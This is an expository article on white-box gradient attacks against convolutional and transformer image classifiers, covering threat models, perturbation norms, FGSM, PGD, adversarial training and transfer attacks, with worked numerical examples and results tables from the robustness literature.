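# White-box gradient attacks on convolutional and transformer image classifiers, and their use in judging randomised defences

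## Adversarial examples and the white-box threat model

An adversarial example is an image altered, within a stated limit, so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. The alteration is often too small for a person to see. Most methods of making adversarial examples are gradient attacks, which use the fact that a neural network is a differentiable function of its input pixels. Anyone with a copy of the network can therefore compute which way to change each pixel to make the answer worse.

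*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons for studying adversarial examples. Some systems have real adversaries. The size of the gap between human and machine vision is of scientific interest in itself. Ordinary testing also misses rare failures. A system that fails on one input in a billion has about a 99.9 per cent chance of passing a million random tests, but someone who searches for the failure may find it quickly.

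### The classifier as a function of its pixels

A colour image is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 255, three per pixel (red, green and blue). Dividing by 255 rescales them to between 0 and 1. Most experiments in this field use one of three datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is a point $x$ with 3,072 coordinates. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). Many networks take ImageNet images at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 coordinates.

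A classifier turns $x$ into a vector of raw scores $z(x)$, the logits, one for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Cross-entropy, $L(x,y) = -\log p_y$, measures how badly the classifier did on an image $x$ whose true class is $y$. It is 0.11 when the true class has probability 0.9, 2.30 when it has probability 0.1, and grows without bound as that probability approaches zero.

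Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss. It does so with backpropagation, an efficient way of applying the chain rule backwards through the layers. An attacker runs the same machinery with the roles exchanged: the weights stay fixed and the pixels move. The derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$. It has one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value goes up. For cross-entropy the chain rule gives

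$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i \left(p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y]\right)\nabla_x z_i$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A small step along this gradient therefore pushes the true class's logit down and pushes each rival's logit up in proportion to the probability that rival already has. (If the classifier is almost certain of the right answer, every coefficient in the sum is close to zero and the gradient nearly vanishes, which causes trouble for some attacks.)

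Convolutional networks and transformers dominate image classification. A convolutional network slides small filters, often three pixels by three, across the image. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, producing a map of where a local pattern occurs. The network applies a simple nonlinear function to these maps, then repeats the process with more layers of filters, usually at progressively coarser resolution. A final linear layer produces the logits. This design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

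A vision transformer makes weaker assumptions than a convolutional network. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, in which the network cuts the image into patches, turns each into a vector (a token) by linear projection, and adds a code for the patch's position, along with one extra token reserved for the classification. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-by-224 image gives 196 patch tokens. The layers that follow apply attention, which scores the similarity of each token to every other, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and updates each token with a weighted average of information from the others. A patch in one corner can therefore influence a patch in the opposite corner in the first layer, while a convolutional network usually needs several layers to combine information from distant pixels. The final state of the classification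 token yields the logits. Both designs are differentiable from end to end, so an attacker can compute the input gradient for either with about as much computation as one step of training.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

People were evading learned classifiers well before deep networks became common. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a linear filter. A linear filter gives every word a fixed weight, so an attacker can start with the words that have the most weight. A nonlinear classifier has no such fixed weights, and some researchers thought this protected it.

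The gradient of a classifier's output shows how a small change to each input value would affect that output, and an attacker can recompute it at each point. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which first appeared in 2013, used it to attack small neural networks and support vector machines, an older type of classifier that separates two classes by a boundary with the widest possible margin. In one demonstration, they trained a support vector machine on 100 MNIST images to tell a 3 from a 7. The attack changed a 3 in steps of 10 grey levels, with a limit of 5,000 grey levels summed over the whole image. The classifier then labelled the digit a 7, although to the eye it only weakly resembled one. The same group also attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, and found that adding between five and ten keywords to a file almost always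 got it past a linear detector.

The other discovery came in the same year from a group with no particular interest in security. Biggio and Roli recount that Szegedy and his co-authors wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, and so looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected to see the object or its background change visibly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, instead found changes that were almost invisible, and gave the altered images the name "adversarial examples". For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for a perturbation $r$ that minimises

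$$c\,|r| + L(x+r,\, l)$$

with all pixels kept between 0 and 1. They solved this with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses gradients, and searched over the constant $c$ for a setting at which the network gave the wrong label. Against AlexNet, the convolutional network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, they turned a random selection of photographs into "ostriches". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

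Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise harmed an MNIST classifier less than adversarial changes did, even when the noise was much larger. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable for a person, but the classifier still got 51 per cent of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. Adversarial images are evidently rare, but they lie very close to ordinary ones.

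Adversarial examples also transfer partly between models. Examples built against one network with two hidden layers made a smaller network of the same kind misclassify 20.3 per cent of images, while somewhat larger random noise caused it no errors. Linear classifiers with no hidden layers are vulnerable too, so depth is not the cause. *Intriguing properties* reports that one such classifier needed an average distortion of 0.062, against 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) emphasises this because many readers had taken the phenomenon for a flaw specific to deep networks.

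### Goals and budgets

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. These rules must be fixed in advance because they determine whether an altered image counts as a successful attack. Carlini and colleagues say that a robustness claim needs a threat model to be falsifiable. Without one, the claim tends to be either impossible to refute or refuted at once, because an attacker with no limits can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that attack success rates measured under different threat models are not directly comparable.

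In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), $C(x)$ is the class that the classifier gives to $x$. An untargeted attack on an image with true class $y$ succeeds if the altered image $x'$ gets any other class, so that $C(x') \neq y$. A targeted attack succeeds only if $C(x') = y^*$ for a class $y^*$ chosen beforehand. The targeted goal is harder, but on ImageNet it can be more informative. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, preferred it there because the dataset has many similar classes, and mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is a minor error. A defender, however, makes the stronger claim by resisting untargeted attacks. Biggio and Roli instead use "targeted" for attacks on particular inputs, and call an attack that aims at a chosen class "error-specific".

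As for what the attacker may change, the standard assumption is that the weights and the training data are out of reach and only the test image can move, by a limited amount. Measuring the amount requires a norm. Write $\delta = x' - x$ for the perturbation. Four measures are in common use:

- $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$
- $\ell_2$, the ordinary straight-line length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$
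- $\ell_1$, the total of all the changes, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$
- $\ell_0$, the number of values that change at all (strictly speaking not a norm, since doubling $\delta$ leaves it the same)

Consider a grey image of only four pixels, and two ways of changing it, in steps of the 0-to-255 scale.

| Change to the four pixels | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +8, −8, +4, 0 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 3 |
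| +20, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

The two changes are equally large in $\ell_1$. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8 permits only the first, and an $\ell_0$ limit of 1 permits only the second. The choice of norm visibly affects attacks on full-size images. Biggio and Roli describe $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks as a faint disturbance spread over every pixel, and $\ell_1$ attacks as a scatter of strongly altered pixels, like salt and pepper.

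The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest perturbation size that the threat model allows. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 8 in either direction, about 3 per cent of the range, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can fall only to 0, because the result must still be a valid image.

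The ImageNet budget is stricter per pixel, but it allows a larger total perturbation because an ImageNet image has far more pixels, and all of them may change at once. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the largest permitted perturbation has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and about 6.1 on ImageNet.

These figures are conventions, and older work uses different ones. Athalye and colleagues used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031 (8/256) for defences on both datasets. Interpreting an $\ell_2$ budget also requires knowing how it is normalised. Theirs are normalised by the number of pixels, so the 0.005 they report for one ImageNet defence is on a different scale from the lengths given above.

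### White-box access and its alternatives

Athalye and colleagues define the white-box setting as one in which the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the whole defence, including the probability distribution of any randomness it uses, but not what the random draws will be. Biggio and Roli's "perfect knowledge" also covers the training data, though an attacker who has the weights does not need that data for a gradient attack. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), the white-box setting has become the most common one for evaluating robustness, because it permits the strongest attacks.

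Other attackers know less than a white-box attacker. A score-based attacker can submit images and read the class probabilities. It can still estimate a gradient by nudging each pixel value in turn up and then down and comparing the two losses, but this naive method takes 6,144 queries per gradient for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for an ImageNet image. Practical methods use fewer queries by probing in random directions. A decision-based attacker sees only the winning label. It can start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and move it towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong.

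A transfer attacker, who may have no access to the target, builds adversarial examples on a substitute model in the hope that they will also fool the target. Biggio and colleagues tested a version of this attack on their PDF detectors. The attacker trained a substitute on only 100 files, using labels obtained from the target, and evaded the target only slightly less often than an attacker with full knowledge. *SoK* (2024), which sets out a framework for describing what attackers know, observes that most work in 2017 and 2018 was on white-box attacks, so finer distinctions in attackers' knowledge received little attention at the time.

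A white-box attacker has the model's weights, so they can query a private copy without limit or train a substitute for it. They can therefore run any attack that a less informed attacker can. Carlini and colleagues conclude that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, and that the reverse does not hold.

Physical attacks also differ in how much control the attacker has over the image. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, mentions stop signs that a vision system misread as speed limit signs after an adversary tampered with its input. An attacker who puts a sticker on a sign may know everything about the network and still be unable to set a single pixel, because distance, lighting and the camera all affect the image. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes stickers designed with full access to a model's gradients as so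 brittle that, without extra measures, they are unlikely to work once printed.

Carlini and colleagues concede that $\ell_p$ budgets match real threats poorly, but hold that a classifier that fails under them will "almost certainly" fail under more realistic threat models too. That seems right for an attacker who can submit image files directly. It is only a reasonable expectation for an attacker who has to use printed images, because they can't control the pixels exactly.

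### Two borderline attackers

Suppose a company uses a public network but shifts each image by a random amount before the network classifies it. An attacker who doesn't know about the shift downloads the network and computes gradients on it. This is in effect a transfer attack, with the bare network as the substitute. It is not a white-box attack, even though the attacker has the weights, because the system under attack includes the shift.

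Carlini and colleagues call an attacker who is unaware of the defence "zero-knowledge". (Biggio and Roli use the term for an attacker who can only query the system.) Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying this case, and they describe surviving such an attack as a bare minimum. This matters when reading older papers on defences, some of which report high accuracy against adversarial examples made for the undefended model.

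A randomised defence might shift each image horizontally and vertically by 0 to 3 pixels, choosing uniformly among the sixteen possible shifts. An attacker who has the source code and knows this distribution is fully white-box, even though they cannot predict the shift for the next image. Carlini and colleagues compare the draw to a cryptographic key, which may stay secret while the algorithm is public. They require that the defender can easily replace such a secret and that nobody can extract it by querying the system. Drawing a new shift for every image meets both requirements. They contrast this with a defence that adds one fixed random vector to the network's output, which an attacker can recover by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A random choice that is made once and then kept is best treated as one of the model's weights, which a white-box attacker knows.

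### Robust accuracy as a worst case

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right whatever the attacker does within the rules. Let $S(x)$ be the permitted set around $x$, meaning every valid image within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. For $N$ test images,

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \min_{x' \in S(x_n)} \mathbf{1}\left[C(x') = y_n\right]$$

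A single misclassified point in $S(x_n)$ sets the $n$th term to zero. Equivalently, $R$ is the share of correctly classified images whose nearest adversarial example lies outside the budget. Some attacks therefore look for the smallest change that causes an error, while others, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), raise the loss within a fixed budget.

Nobody can compute the minimum by brute force. With a budget of 8/255 each value of a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so the permitted set holds as many as $17^{3072}$ images, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. An attack examines a tiny part of that set and returns one candidate $x'_A$. Because a minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any one member,

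$$\min_{x' \in S(x)} \mathbf{1}\left[C(x')=y\right] \;\le\; \mathbf{1}\left[C(x'_A)=y\right]$$

and averaging over the test images shows that accuracy under any particular attack is at least as high as $R$. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one. Say a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 500 of these. The measured figure is 45 per cent. If a second attack finds 30 more, on images that the first had failed to change, the figure becomes 42 per cent, with the classifier exactly as it was. The true value may be 42 per cent or it may be zero. A bound from below would take a proof that covers every point in the set.

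Biggio and Roli write that white-box testing provides "empirical upper bounds on the performance degradation". They mean that an attacker with less knowledge can do no more damage than a fully informed attacker who attacks optimally. A real attack may be far from optimal, in which case its result understates the possible damage.

Some early attacks made classifiers look more robust than they were. Biggio and Roli cite a 2013 paper by Šrndić and Laskov, whose most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDFs succeeded for only 0.025 per cent of the files. Šrndić and Laskov attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli point out that the attack suited linear classifiers, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack to show that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable too. In experiments by Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first seemed much more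 robust than support vector machines, because the gradient was close to zero for most files and the search stopped after a few steps. They then added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones. This gave the search a direction to follow, and many more files evaded detection at the same budget.

For a classifier that draws random numbers, "correct" becomes a probability. If $C_r$ is the classifier under draw $r$, the contribution of one image to robust accuracy is

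$$\min_{x' \in S(x)} \Pr_r\left[C_r(x') = y\right]$$

The minimum is outside the probability because the attacker must commit to an image before the draw. An attacker who could foresee the draw could choose a different $x'$ for each $r$, and would do at least as well. Suppose a defence has two equally likely draws, each with adversarial examples but none in common. An attacker who foresees the draw always succeeds, while a white-box attacker, who knows only the distribution, succeeds half the time.

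## Raising the loss within a fixed budget: FGSM and PGD

Robust accuracy depends on whether the permitted set around each image contains a misclassified input. An attacker can't use gradients to search for one directly, because classification error changes only at class boundaries and its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere. The attacker instead raises the loss, hoping that this will change the prediction. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above log 10 (about 2.30) guarantees a wrong prediction, because the true class then has a probability below one tenth and some other class must have a higher one. A cross-entropy below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct prediction. Between these values, the prediction may be right or wrong.

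### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Close to the original image the loss is almost linear in the perturbation:

$$L(x+\delta,\,y) \approx L(x,y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x,y)$$

An $\ell_\infty$ budget lets each $\delta_i$ take any value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, whatever the others do. The attacker can therefore maximise the sum one term at a time. Each term $g_i\delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ has the sign of $g_i$ and the full size $\varepsilon$, which gives

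$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

This raises the linearised loss by $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$, and no other perturbation in the budget raises it further. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The method needs one backpropagation, then clips any pixel value that has left the valid range. Only the signs of the gradient matter, because this norm limits the change to each pixel value separately. A pixel value with a tiny gradient therefore moves as far as one with a large gradient.

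Under an $\ell_2$ budget, a larger change to one value leaves less of the budget for the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the linearised increase in loss, $g^\top\delta$, is at most $\lVert g\rVert_2\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, with equality when $\delta$ points along $g$. The best perturbation is therefore $\varepsilon\, g/\lVert g\rVert_2$, which raises the linearised loss by $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) call this the fast gradient method in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. Under an $\ell_1$ budget, the best perturbation changes only the value with the largest absolute gradient, by the full $\varepsilon$.

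A worked example shows why such small changes can do so much. Take a linear score on the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, let every weight be 0.01 in size, and set the budget to 4/255, or about 0.0157. If every change has the same sign as its weight, each contributes 0.000157 and the score moves by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 23.6$$

If the changes are just as large but have random signs, most of them cancel. The score then typically moves by the contribution of one value times the square root of the number of values, or about 0.06. The aligned perturbation moves the score 388 times as far, though no pixel changes by more than four grey levels in either case. For a two-class logistic classifier, a score of −10 gives one class a probability of 99.995 per cent. Adding 23.6 raises the score to +13.6, which makes the classifier even more confident in the other class.

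*Explaining and Harnessing* gives the general case. With $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the score moves by $\varepsilon mn$, which grows with the number of inputs while the largest change to any single input stays at $\varepsilon$. This assumes that $m$ stays fixed as the image grows. A model trained on larger images might learn smaller weights, so the number of pixels alone does not determine how vulnerable a model is.

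In the same paper, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 made a classifier with no hidden layers misread 99.9 per cent of MNIST digits. A deeper network misread 89.4 per cent, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. That budget is eight times the usual one for CIFAR-10 today. The paper's justification is that MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them after the attack. For a logistic classifier that separates 3s from 7s, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget because the score is linear, and it raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent.

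### Where the linear approximation fails

Deep networks are nonlinear enough to matter within a normal budget. For example, an attack might have a budget of 8 on a two-pixel image with values 120 and 3 on the 0-to-255 scale. If changing these pixels by $a$ and $b$ respectively raises the loss by $2a - b + ab/4$ in some small unit, the gradient at the original image is $(2, -1)$. FGSM therefore raises the first pixel to 128 and lowers the second to 0, the minimum value.

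The linear approximation predicts a rise of 19 at that point, but the actual rise is 13 because the product term subtracts 6. The highest loss in the permitted set is at (128, 11), where the rise is 24, although the approximation predicts only 8. FGSM moved the second pixel the wrong way because the gradient with respect to that pixel changes sign once the first pixel has risen by more than 4.

Many networks are built from units that pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is exactly linear within each of many regions of image space, and its slope changes at their borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located these borders along straight lines through image space. Images and their FGSM versions lay in different regions, and lines in the FGSM direction tended to cross more borders than lines in random directions. The paper concludes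 that this refutes the assumption that networks are linear around each image. It does refute the literal assumption, but many small aligned changes can still add up to raise the loss, because the loss can keep rising even as its slope changes.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3, a convolutional network. Even the smallest budgets halved the network's accuracy. Larger budgets barely reduced it further until $\varepsilon$ reached 32/255, when the perturbation is easy to see. If the loss had kept rising linearly, the larger budgets would have caused far more errors.

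### Many steps: the basic iterative method and PGD

The natural remedy is to take several short steps, recomputing the gradient before each one. Kurakin et al. called this the basic iterative method, and other papers call it I-FGSM. They changed each pixel value by one grey level per step, then clipped it to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and to the range from 0 to 255. They used the smaller of $\varepsilon+4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$ steps, or ten steps when $\varepsilon=8$.

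A targeted version lowers the loss for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Even at fairly small budgets, it made the network misclassify most images.

Attacks that take several gradient steps succeed much more often than those that take one. When Dong and colleagues attacked four convolutional ImageNet networks, single-step FGSM succeeded on 55.3 to 72.9 per cent of images, and its iterative version, I-FGSM, succeeded on 98.6 to 100 per cent.

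In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started the same iteration from random points and called it projected gradient descent (PGD), its name in the optimisation literature. The descent is on the negative of the loss. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, PGD works as follows.

```
PGD(image x, class y, budget ε, step α, steps T, restarts R)

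repeat R times:
    x' ← x + noise, each entry uniform between −ε and ε
    x' ← clip x' to [0, 1]
    repeat T times:
        g  ← gradient of L(x', y) with respect to x'
        x' ← x' + α · sign(g)
        x' ← clip x' to [x − ε, x + ε]     (projection)
        x' ← clip x' to [0, 1]             (valid pixels)
        if C(x') ≠ y: return x'            (success)
return failure
```

Projection replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. For $\ell_\infty$, projection clips each value separately. For $\ell_2$, the attacker steps along $g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ and, if the perturbation is longer than $\varepsilon$, scales it back to that length. The random start can help the attack succeed when the gradient at the original image is misleading. It also makes restarts useful, because a second run from the same point would follow the same path. An implementation that checks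 only the final point can miss an adversarial example from an earlier step.

To illustrate the steps on the two-pixel image, let the random start be (123, 4) and the step size 6. At the start, $a=3$ and $b=1$, so the gradient $(2+b/4,\; -1+a/4)$ equals $(2.25,\,-0.25)$.

| Stage | First pixel | Second pixel | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 123 | 4 | 5.75 |
| Step 1, signs (+, −) | 129 | −2 | |
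| Projection to [112, 128] and [−5, 11] | 128 | −2 | |
| Clipping to valid pixels | 128 | 0 | 13 |
| Step 2, signs (+, +) | 134 | 6 | |
| Projection | 128 | 6 | |
| Clipping (no effect) | 128 | 6 | 19 |

After its first step, PGD is at the same point where FGSM ended. The gradient there is $(1.25,\,1)$, so the second step moves the second pixel back in the opposite direction. A third step would raise the loss to 11, the maximum in the permitted set.

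The attacker has to choose a step size and a number of steps that let a run cross the allowed set. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of 2 grey levels with a budget of 8, so a pixel value could move 14 of the 16 levels from one edge of the set to the other. Later attacks adjust the step size automatically. Each step requires a gradient computation, so 100 steps with 20 restarts can take 2,000 computations for one image, whereas FGSM takes one.

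### Adversarial training

The same attacks can make a network more robust. In adversarial training, the defender attacks the network as it learns and trains it on the altered examples. *Explaining and Harnessing* did this with FGSM, giving equal weight to the loss on ordinary digits and on altered ones. The error rate of an MNIST network on FGSM examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2 per cent or higher, as expected from the cancelling signs in the worked example.

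Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a single problem, with $\theta$ standing for the network's weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L_\theta(x', y)\right]$$

Training is the outer minimisation, with the attack as the inner maximisation. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted change to that image can fool the network. In practice the defender runs PGD on each batch of images and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the points PGD found. For smooth functions this is justified by Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of the loss at an exact maximiser gives a direction that lowers the maximum. The networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maximisers, so neither condition holds exactly, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

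The table gives the accuracy of the resulting convolutional networks, in per cent.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD, short run (40 steps; 7 steps) | 93.2 | 50.0 |
| PGD, longest run (100 steps with 20 restarts; 20 steps) | 89.3 | 45.8 |

Training against PGD was a large improvement, since an ordinarily trained MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.2 to 6.4 per cent under FGSM alone. But it reduced accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of network reached 95.2 per cent with ordinary training, about eight points more than with PGD training. Network size also mattered, as small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to one class. These results were exceptional in 2017, but later work has surpassed them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with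 an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, measured 59.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a stronger set of attacks, for a network trained with additional data.

### Does PGD stand for every first-order attacker?

Mądry and colleagues also conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss will not find much better maxima than PGD does, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore be robust to all such "first-order" attackers. They compared this to cryptography, where a system has to resist only opponents with realistic computing power.

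Their main evidence came from running PGD repeatedly from different starting points. For each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran it from 100,000 random points in the permitted set, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The runs ended at many different maxima, about as far apart as two random points in the set, but the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers.

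If none of 100,000 runs from random starting points reaches a better maximum, then with 95 per cent confidence fewer than about 3 in 100,000 such points lead to one. This bound does not apply to an attacker who chooses starting points differently or maximises a different loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist.

The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks. Three years later, Croce and Hein attacked the public versions with four different methods and counted the network as failing on an image if any of them succeeded. Accuracy under attack fell from 47.04 to 44.04 per cent for the CIFAR-10 network, and from 89.62 to 88.50 per cent for the MNIST network.

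On MNIST, the most effective of the four methods was Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. On its own it reduced accuracy to 88.56 per cent, while the two variants of PGD each reduced it to 90.57 per cent. This does not contradict a conjecture about gradient attackers, but it is evidence against treating PGD as the strongest attack of any kind.

The result was different for a CIFAR-10 network from Pang and colleagues, which Croce and Hein also tested. Their version of PGD left the network with 89.48 per cent accuracy when it maximised cross-entropy, but zero when it maximised another loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. Both attacks are first-order. The conjecture that PGD on cross-entropy can stand for all first-order attackers was based on ordinary networks and networks trained against PGD, so it can't be applied without checking to a defence that distorts the loss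 surface in some new way.

### Why surviving FGSM proves little

Some early papers on defences reported accuracy under FGSM alone. Mądry and colleagues cite one by Shaham and colleagues, which reported 70 per cent accuracy at a budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier can identify a uniformly grey image. The FGSM figure must therefore have been far above the true robust accuracy.

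Training against FGSM can produce the same error on purpose-built networks. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks against several one-step attacks with a budget of 8/255, then tested the networks using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy, unaltered images (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18 | 0.00 |
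| Random start, one step of 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random start, one step of 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random start, one step of 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46 | 50.69 |

They named the failure "catastrophic overfitting". A network that has been gaining real robustness suddenly loses all of it within a couple of passes through the training data. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows this happening around the thirteenth pass. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack collapses just as accuracy under FGSM jumps, so anyone tracking only FGSM accuracy would think the network had become much more robust.

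Wong and colleagues suggest that the training examples are too uniform. Starting from the original image, FGSM moves each value by exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, apart from the rare value with a zero gradient. A step of 16/255 from a random start is also long enough to push every value to the edge of the budget. The network can then learn to give right answers only at those extreme values. With a step of 8/255, a value that starts below its original level and moves up ends in the interior of the budget, so training includes intermediate changes too. In support of this, PGD perturbations against the collapsed networks lay in the interior more often than those against healthy ones.

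*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the failure as gradient masking, in which the network learns gradients that no longer point towards adversarial examples. The two accounts are consistent, because a loss that is low at the corners and high in between must curve sharply.

Wong and colleagues detected the collapse with little computation by running five steps of PGD on one batch of training images after each pass, and stopped training when accuracy dropped. This gave accuracies of 38.86 and 40.38 per cent in the two settings that had otherwise ended at zero. Other researchers changed the training attack. According to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), one remedy drops the projection and enlarges the perturbation, and another, GradAlign, brings the gradients at clean and altered images closer together. It also finds that the remedies do not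 adequately explain the mechanism. *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for measuring how well newer methods avoid the collapse.

FGSM is still useful for training. With random starts and some general techniques for faster training, Wong and colleagues used it to reach 45 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about 6 minutes. The original PGD code took nearly 83 hours on their hardware to reach similar accuracy.

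They also checked small MNIST networks with an exact solver, which can prove that an image has no adversarial example within a given budget. At a budget of 0.1, the FGSM-trained network had 97.53 per cent accuracy under PGD and a proven accuracy of 96.8 per cent. The proof confirmed that the network was robust, and the PGD figure, which is an upper bound, was unusually close to the proven one. The solver was too slow to run the same test at 0.3 or on networks for larger datasets, so those cases have to be tested with a strong attack instead.

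### Momentum and transfer between models

More steps make a better attack on the network that supplies the gradients, but often a worse one on other networks. Dong and colleagues describe the iterated attack as overfitting its source: it settles into a local maximum peculiar to one model. Their momentum iterative method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along its sign:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x'_t,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(x'_t,y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x'_{t+1} = x'_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})$$

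Dividing by the $\ell_1$ norm stops steps with unusually large gradients from dominating the sum. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how long past gradients influence the sum, and setting $\mu=0$ gives I-FGSM. Summing gradients reinforces directions that recur across steps and cancels those that flip from step to step.

The success rates below, in per cent, are for examples built on Inception v3.

| Attack | Inception v3 itself | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 |
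|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 16.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 35.6 |

Adding momentum to the iterated attack more than doubles its success rate on networks whose gradients it did not use. Attacking several source models at once raises the rate further. Dong and colleagues found that averaging the models' logits worked better than averaging their probabilities or losses, and they won both the targeted and untargeted attack contests at the 2017 NIPS conference.

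Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, smoothed the gradient over the region around the current image. Their method, VMI-FGSM, averages the gradients at 20 random points in that region, subtracts the gradient at the image itself, and adds the difference to the gradient used in the next step. On their 1,000 ImageNet images, the transfer rate from Inception v3 to Inception v4 was 43.6 per cent with MI-FGSM and 71.7 per cent with VMI-FGSM. Both methods had a white-box success rate of 100 per cent.

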